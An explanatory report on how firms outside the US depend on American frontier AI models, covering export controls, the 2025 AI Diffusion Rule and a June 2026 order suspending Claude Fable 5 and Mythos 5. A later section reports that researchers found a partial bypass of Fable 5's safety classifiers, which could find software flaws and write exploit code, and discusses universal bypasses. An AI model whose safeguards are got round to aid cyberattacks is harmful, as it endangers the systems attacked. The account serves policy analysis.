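# Dependence on US Frontier AI Models Outside the United States: Model Access, Chip Export Controls and Safety Oversight

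## How companies outside the United States depend on American AI models

A large language model is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language with text, code or other output. Companies in most countries now build these models into their products and office systems. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and most come from a handful of US companies, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini).

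Customers abroad rarely hold a copy of the American model they use. They pay to send requests to a model on computers that a US company operates, so the company can cut off their access. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide after the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to them.

Losing access to an American model would hurt some companies much more than others. An office that uses one to tidy up its emails can go back to doing without it, but a company whose product consists mostly of the model's answers may immediately have nothing to sell.

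### The layers of reliance

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge survey of national AI policies, divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. For a company that uses AI rather than building it, five layers matter most: chips, data centres, model weights, access and applications.

AI models are trained and run on specialised chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so American control over these chips depends more on design and law than on factories. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the US research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce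 less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Epoch AI traced chip shipments through customs records and estimated that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to data centres in the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries together. The US share is still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, put it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18% of the world total, but many of its chips are less powerful.

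A data centre can use one country's land and electricity while belonging to a company based in another. Epoch AI estimated that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure includes chips located outside the United States, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the large US cloud companies fairly often build data centres abroad. Liu and Turobov found similar mismatches between location and ownership throughout the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnam hosts four. In their view, neither hosting a position nor being home to the companies linked to it is enough by itself to give a government control.

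Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The developers of the leading US models keep their weights secret. US companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the Stanford survey, but a model can be notable without being at the frontier, so these counts are an imperfect measure of who has frontier models. Developers' computing power is a useful second measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, all of which belong to US companies. The table gives its median estimates of their computing power in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, with Epoch AI's 90% confidence ranges.

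| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. OpenAI rents it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents it mainly from Amazon and Google. A foreign customer of either lab therefore also relies on that lab's suppliers, usually without a contract with them.

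Access means permission to send requests to a model. The developer or a cloud company grants this permission by contract and can withdraw it under the same contract. The application is the product that end customers see, such as a chatbot on a bank's website. It is the only layer that a company outside the United States usually controls outright, and the one where it has obligations to its own customers.

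Some analysts do not see this concentration as a problem for US allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. On that view, an allied country gains more by building data centres with the United States than by trying to do without it.

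### Three ways to use a model

Most companies use a model through its developer's API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, where the model runs. The customer holds only an access key. The developer can cancel the key, refuse requests from a whole country, cap the number of requests or retire the model, all with immediate effect. It can also change the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. A government that wants to stop the service needs to deal only with the developer.

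A company can also use a copy of a model hosted by a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer other developers' models, and many large businesses prefer this option because they already have a contract and security arrangements with the cloud company. They can often choose the country in which their data stays. They still do not receive the model's weights, and both the developer and the cloud company can end the service.

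A copy of a model hosted on a cloud platform gives customers some protection against a breakdown at the developer, but it gave none in June 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site that relied on Anthropic's statement, listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, along with Anthropic's API, among the services that lost the two models. A customer who had paid for the same model through two of these channels therefore lost access through both. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that sessions in progress began to fail.

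Finally, a company can download the weights of an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for anyone to run on hardware they own or rent. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy remotely. But the developer can withhold the next version or publish it on stricter terms, and the company needs chips to run the model. If it rents them from a US cloud provider, the provider can close its account, although the company can then move the weights elsewhere.

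Downloading a model's weights does not end reliance on American chips either. The Hugging Face study *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's website, the main one for sharing such models. Many of the top US and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose documents recorded training on Huawei chips, though developers disclose their hardware inconsistently, so there may be others. Training also needs far more hardware than running a finished model. A company can expect to keep a model it has downloaded, but the supply of better ones still depends in part on chips that the United States controls. Downloadable models also trail the best closed ones by some months.

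### Export controls in plain terms

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most export controls through the Export Administration Regulations, under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations sort controlled items into numbered categories. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's category, destination, recipient and intended use. The controls can still apply after an item has left the country, so sending it on from one foreign country to another, called a reexport, may also need a licence.

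An export can also take place without anything leaving the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and certain protected persons such as refugees. An Indian engineer in California on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person under these rules, but would not be one with a green card.

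Lawyers disagree on whether these export controls cover a customer who only sends requests to a model and never sees its weights or source code. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown took this as a sign that BIS did not yet have that power.

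The argument for the government's position relies on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Someone who sends a model enough questions can use the answers to reproduce part of its ability, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, anticipated this argument and rejected it. Engineers can also work back, with difficulty, from object code (the form of a program that a computer executes) to source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to accept the government's position and called its legal authority plausible, though he found the facts murky.

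For a customer abroad, the form of a control may matter more than this dispute. If BIS publishes a rule, the rule applies to every exporter of the item, and a company in another country can read it and judge whether it is affected. For example, the Commerce Department introduced an interim rule in November 2026 that restricts remote access to advanced AI chips and servers by people in some countries, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Remote access here means using chips in a data centre from another country, with no chip crossing a border.

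BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. The government does not publish these letters, and they often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm HSF Kramer warned that BIS's growing reliance on them makes the requirements more volatile and open to quick reversal. Foreign customers of a company that receives a letter cannot read it and will probably learn of it when the service stops. Even if the letter's legal basis is doubtful, the supplier will probably comply before contesting it, so those customers are unlikely to benefit much in the short run. In June 2026 Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of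 going to court.

### Example: a software firm in Bengaluru

Suppose a software firm in Bengaluru, with a small sales office in California, sells a customer-service product to Indian banks and online shops. When a bank's customer types a question, the firm's software adds the relevant bank policies and account details and sends everything to a US frontier model, which a US cloud company hosts in a data centre in Mumbai. The model drafts a reply, and the software checks it and sends it to the customer.

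The firm wrote its own software, and all the equipment may be in India, but each of the following decisions by a US company or agency could interrupt or hinder the product.

| Who decides | Decision | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Suspends the firm's access or stops serving India | Replies stop at once |
| Model developer | Retires the version that the firm built on | The firm must adapt and retest its product on another version |
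| Model developer | Tightens the model's safeguards | The model may refuse some ordinary requests |
| Model developer, with the US government | Holds a new model back for review, then gives it to selected partners first | The product keeps running, but improvements and fixes come late |
| Cloud company | Closes the firm's account or stops hosting the model | Replies stop unless the firm also has an account with the developer |
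| BIS | Writes to the developer, requiring a licence for use by foreign persons | Replies stop in India, and staff in California on temporary visas lose access too |
| BIS | Restricts remote access to advanced chips, in a rule that covers India | The firm may be unable to rent chips abroad to run a downloaded model instead |
| BIS | Refuses a licence for chips that an Indian data centre has ordered | Local computing capacity becomes scarcer |
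| US Treasury | Places sanctions on the firm or on one of its clients | US suppliers must stop the service that the sanctions cover |

Some disruptions to model access are much more likely than others. Developers routinely retire old versions, whereas Treasury sanctions on an ordinary Indian software firm are very unlikely. Delays to new models became a practical concern in June 2026, when a presidential order set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) lists customer-service platforms among the products these delays could affect. It also notes that if the next version of a model fixes a known flaw, businesses may have to live with the flaw for another month.

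Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised in June 2026 that companies may have to control every system that routes requests to a restricted model, including internal tools and autonomous agents that call it through an API. The Bengaluru product routes requests to such a model, so this advice covers it even though the bank's customer never logs in to an American service.

If the model became unavailable, the firm would still have its source code, its written instructions for the model, its test questions and whatever records of past conversations its contracts let it keep. It would also still be bound by its contracts with the banks, including any promise to keep the service running. If it had paid the developer to adapt a version of the model to its needs, it would probably lose that version too, since the provider normally keeps the adapted weights. Instructions tuned to one model often work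 less well on another, so the quality of the replies might fall after a switch, at least for some weeks.

Hayes and colleagues advise businesses to build their systems so that they can swap one model for another. This would have helped in June 2026, because the order named only two models from one developer. If a rule covered all frontier models, switching to a second American model would not help. A business would need a downloaded model that it had already tested, and access to chips that could run it.

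### Who can withhold access, with what notice, and what it does to safety

The same questions apply to chips, weights and access. One is who can withhold them, and on what authority. A company may do so under its contract or an agency under a statute, and sometimes a company acts on an informal request from officials. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, adds a test of whether those who decide have published their criteria and whether anyone they exclude can appeal.

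The amount of notice a user gets also matters. A firm with six months' notice can test a replacement and renegotiate its contracts. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice in June 2026, according to HSF Kramer, and Anthropic's customers had no warning.

The decision's effect on safety is the hardest to settle because it can both reduce and increase risk. The US government acted in June 2026 out of concern that users could get past the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks, and attackers cannot use a model that nobody can reach. But defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the cut-off hurt them. Independent testers also lose access, which RUSI expects them to need more of as models grow more capable, so that they can help developers find weaknesses. And when a company switches to a downloaded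 model for fear of losing a hosted one, the new model's developer cannot monitor its use or cut off anyone who misuses it.

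## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: chips and model weights rationed by country

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Most people call it the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule, so the limits never applied in practice.

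The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) counted the rule among the Biden administration's most ambitious economic policies. The rule is still worth knowing in detail because BIS published its reasons and numbers.

### Three groups of countries

BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to China since October 2022, and a year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including the Gulf states. Those controls were meant to keep even small quantities out of those countries. The Diffusion Rule, which targeted large quantities anywhere, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement to a different degree for each of three groups of countries.

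| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partner countries | In the EU: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Finland. Elsewhere: the UK, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand | No licence needed if the buyer accepts certain conditions |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | BIS normally grants licences up to a national cap, then refuses them |
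| Embargoed group | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | BIS normally refuses licences, as before |

BIS gave two criteria for the partner list. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and local firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. These criteria were so broad that a government left off the list could not easily tell what it would have to change.

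The rule treated European Union members differently. Its partner list included ten of the 27, but not Poland, Portugal, Greece and others, according to the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A German company could buy chips without a licence, but it had to promise not to pass them on to anyone in Poland without US permission, even though goods normally move freely between the two countries.

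India and the Gulf states were in the middle group. The Gulf states already needed licences, but the requirement was new for India. Every country in the group had the same basic cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could import no more under it than Iceland could.

The rule also classed companies by the country of their ultimate parent. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gave the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely. Volvo would have counted as Chinese even though Sweden was a partner country.

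### Exceptions and approved operators

A buyer in the middle group could import a small number of chips each year without a licence. It had to buy them directly rather than through a distributor and certify that it was within its annual limit. These orders did not count towards the national cap, which covered only licensed chips.

A government could also have its country's cap doubled by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. For larger amounts, the owner of a data centre could apply to become a "validated end user", an operator that BIS had approved in advance. There were two kinds of approval:

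- **Universal operators** had to have their headquarters in the United States or a partner country. One approval let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one country there. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
- **National operators** could come from the middle group too. They needed a separate approval for each country and had a limit there that rose every few months until 2027.

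King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that both kinds of operator had to meet detailed requirements on ownership, staff vetting and cybersecurity, and report all their chips to BIS twice a year. They also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. The rule also banned windows in the core server areas. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval, and a national operator could also lose it if either government ended the agreement between the two countries.

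Chips that went to approved operators did not count towards the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This gave middle-group governments a reason to host American cloud companies. A government that wanted its own computers would quickly reach the cap, while Amazon or Microsoft could add a data centre in the same country without using any of the cap. The rule would probably have put more computing in these countries, with more of it under American ownership.

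### The cap in numbers

The rule measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Each middle-group country had a total allowance of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. This equals 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the same figure. Less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the allowance. The table converts the rule's other limits in the same way.

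| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer in one year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with a doubled cap | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national operator in one country, early 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
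| One national operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Epoch AI estimated that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of 690,000 H100s in March 2026. A middle-group country's three-year allowance would have supplied about 7% of that. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI infers much of its data from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the computing figure were too high by that much, the site would still have about ten times the allowance.

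The cap looked less severe when BIS wrote it, because the largest data centre in late 2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, only twice a country's allowance. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has since doubled about every seven months, but the rule fixed the basic cap until the end of 2027.

Some middle-group countries now have far more computing power than the cap would have allowed. Epoch AI estimates that one data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia reached 280,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, more than five times the basic cap and more than twice what a single national operator would have been allowed by then. Because of the 7% limit, a universal operator could have built it only if it owned about 4 million H100 equivalents worldwide.

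### Why the rule controlled weights but not ordinary use

The Diffusion Rule also put the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, that were trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of ability and said it would consider better measures if they became available. BIS did not control models trained with less compute because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

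Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could use an exception that let them store the weights in any country outside the embargoed group, if the data centre was secure enough. BIS would normally refuse a licence for companies headquartered elsewhere. An American cloud company could therefore have kept a controlled model on its servers in Mumbai, but an Indian cloud company generally could not have received a copy.

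The control applied even to models that no American had worked on. If a French developer trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips, the weights came under US export law because the chips were subject to it. The developer would have needed a US licence to send the weights to an Indian company.

A middle-group country could reach the threshold. Large training runs typically use chips at around 40% of their peak speed, and at that rate 50,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS said the caps would let middle-group countries develop models "short of the frontier". That would be true only if the frontier kept moving well past 10^26 operations or the country's chips were spread among many owners.

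Open-weight models were exempt at any size. BIS knew of none that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought their benefits outweighed their risks for now. Small research groups could use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the risks for themselves. BIS said it would keep watching for new risks.

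Closed models less capable than the best open model were also exempt, since there was little reason to steal them. A strong open release from any country, including China, would therefore have lifted the control on some American models. The exemptions did not cover the most capable closed models, which BIS most wanted to protect, so *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstates their effect when it argues that they made the weight control "largely symbolic". However, the control could not restrict access to a dangerous ability that an open model already had.

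The exemption for open weights continued after the rule ended. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, indicated in August 2025 that the Trump administration also opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

BIS put no new limits on using a closed model through an API. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall, so a terrorist group that obtained them once could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards more easily. API access doesn't hand over the weights, so BIS expected it to give people around the world the benefits of frontier models at a lower risk. The Bengaluru firm in the earlier example could have kept using the API under this rule, whereas the June 2026 order restricted this kind of use for two models.

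The rule restricted renting out chips to train models, but not to run finished ones. Buyers in partner countries had to promise not to rent their chips to companies from outside the group for training models large enough to fall under the weight control.

### The case for the rule

BIS wanted the largest training clusters to stay in places where theft and diversion were less likely. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide licence requirement would have shown BIS where large orders were going, and the caps would have limited how many chips could be diverted through any one middle-group country.

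The rule also used access to chips as an incentive to meet American security standards. A data-centre company in India or Saudi Arabia that met them could apply for far more chips than the basic cap allowed. This might have worked well for large operators, which could spread the cost of guards, audits and staff vetting over many chips. A university or a small company would have found the standards much harder to meet.

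BIS also expected a safety benefit from spreading the most advanced weights and the largest clusters in stages, which would allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections. That is a reasonable argument for delay, but the rule did not require anyone to test a model during that time. Its security conditions protected models from theft but did not address how the models might behave.

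In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 2025), Anthropic called the rule essential for competing with China and reducing chip smuggling, and asked the new administration to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule, because it limited where potential competitors could train large models but did not restrict Anthropic's own API sales abroad.

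### Objections from chip makers and governments

Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day of its release. It argued that the rule would give officials control over how American chips were sold around the world and would weaken US competitiveness. SemiAnalysis expected a large effect on Nvidia in the medium term, mainly because tighter limits on Chinese access would shrink the company's market. It doubted that Western demand would make up the difference.

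The same day, the European Commission objected that some EU members would have less access than others. It said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split was especially awkward for the EU because its members share a single market and many of those in the middle group are also US allies in NATO.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* criticised the rule for creating an artificial shortage of chips in about 150 countries and letting a few American companies decide who got them. It also said it was unclear which national operators BIS would favour. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the system sweeping and interventionist because it regulated how many chips buyers could have, where they could use them and how they had to secure them.

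A common worry was that countries facing a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. Most could not have done so at scale in the short run, because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. The risk was greater over a decade, because a government that expects rationing has a reason to pay for alternatives even if they are worse.

The rule treated foreign customers more predictably than the June 2026 order did. BIS published the limits, gave exporters about four months to prepare and invited comments. But foreign governments had no vote on the rule. BIS also planned to review the allowances every year, so an Indian company planning a data centre for 2028 could not have known how many chips it would be able to buy.

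### The rescission and the missing replacement

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The European Commission had made an argument close to the last of these in January.

BIS said it would formally rescind the rule through a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reported. BIS also promised a replacement but gave no date. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS issued guidance the same day on preventing the diversion of chips. It warned that using certain Huawei chips could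 violate US export controls and that companies could face penalties for letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

Formal withdrawal was slow. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the partner list was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 28 July 2025, with no countries listed as having earned a doubled cap. In July 2026, the Federal Register's online record for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule included a planned action titled "Rescinding" but still did not note a rescission. Exporters could ignore the caps because BIS had said it would not enforce them, which is a weaker assurance than a repeal.

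BIS has since dealt with chip exports piece by piece instead of setting a quota for every country. Its January 2026 rule, for example, allows limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that these sales could amount to about 890,000 chips, nearly 18 times the 50,000 older H100 chips that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years.

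## The June 2026 order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, thirteen months after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Just Security, no export control had applied to the use of these models before. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that night, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

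### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. When a user asks it about certain cybersecurity or biology topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for selected organisations in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and fixing security flaws. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

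| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21pm Eastern time; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet in Évian, France; the United States refuses a British request for an exemption |
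| 18 June | Four members of Congress send Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time the order arrived, which was Friday evening in Washington, 10:21pm in London and almost 3am on Saturday in Bengaluru. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which quoted from it. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying, according to Miami Herald's *US saw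 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not bar US citizens from using Fable 5. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An online service can usually tell which country a customer's payment card and internet connection come from, but neither shows citizenship. Anthropic can't use them to distinguish a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago from an American colleague, and an American on holiday in Lisbon looks foreign.

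Business accounts are harder to sort because the account holder is a company and the user may be any of its employees. Suppose an insurer in Ohio builds Fable 5 into its claims software. Anthropic sees the insurer's access key but may know nothing about the claims staff. If one of them is in the country on a temporary visa, the government could treat the model's answers to her as deemed exports. Even if she were forbidden to log in to Claude, she could still use Fable 5 through the claims software, which is the kind of indirect use that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned about.

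A passport check would not have matched the rule either. Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which does not include green card holders or refugees, although Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, described the order as limiting the models to US citizens. Anthropic would have had to ask hundreds of millions of users about their immigration status.

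The administration may have wanted a complete shutdown anyway. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cited an official as saying that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relayed a report that the aim had been to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them. If that is right, export law was useful because the Commerce Department has no general power to recall an AI model from American customers, but it could impose a condition that Anthropic could meet only by recalling the model itself.

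### What customers kept and what they had to check

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, since 9 June, so many customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. The products most at risk were those that had already moved to Fable 5 or were set to adopt a developer's newest model automatically. Legion LegalTech told the court that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). That is a strong claim about such a new model, but it suggests that some companies quickly rebuild their products around new releases.

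Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their live and test systems for aliases, routing rules, fallback settings and anything else that still pointed to either model. It also advised them to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, ask vendors whether they were still passing requests on, and record when access ended and which model replaced it. The replacement might need its own review. For example, a bank that had promised its regulator to validate any new model before customers see its answers could break that promise by moving to Opus 4.8 too quickly.

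These checks were mostly a precaution while both models were off. They would have mattered much more if Anthropic had restored Fable 5 for Americans only, because thousands of companies might then have had to screen their own users by nationality.

### Two accounts of the danger

Researchers at Amazon found and reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also builds competing models. Trump later said that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in (Quartz, 2026).

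David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's side the day after the order. He said officials had told Anthropic about the problem, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied that the risk was not serious and refused to fix it. Sacks said Anthropic had always called for safety to come first but was now putting its consumer product ahead of it. He added that the administration had acted reluctantly and that the matter "should be easily resolved".

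Officials gave other reasons as well. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. One person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their talks. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

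These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards and check more closely who was using Mythos. It could do little about weak government systems, and that weakness would be a reason to hold back any model with these abilities, even one with no known flaw in its safeguards.

Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. By its account, the report showed Fable 5 finding a few software flaws and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight other models that Anthropic tested on the demonstration could write the code, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

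Anthropic also argued that the design of its safeguards made this kind of failure unimportant. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so that a user who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. A "universal" bypass, which would open up a wide range of harmful abilities, would be far more serious. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, although Anthropic expects somebody eventually will.

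The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of how much the bypass revealed. Anthropic ran the comparisons itself while preparing to go public, so it had reasons to play the problem down. But it also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Just Security criticised the department for not releasing the order or its reasons at the time.

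It is harder to judge whether Amodei refused to act. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, and that officials contacted the company on the Friday of the order. That would have left Anthropic less than a day to agree to a fix.

### The terms of release

Senior Anthropic staff, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials for two weeks. Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz.

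On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days foreign employees of approved organisations could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

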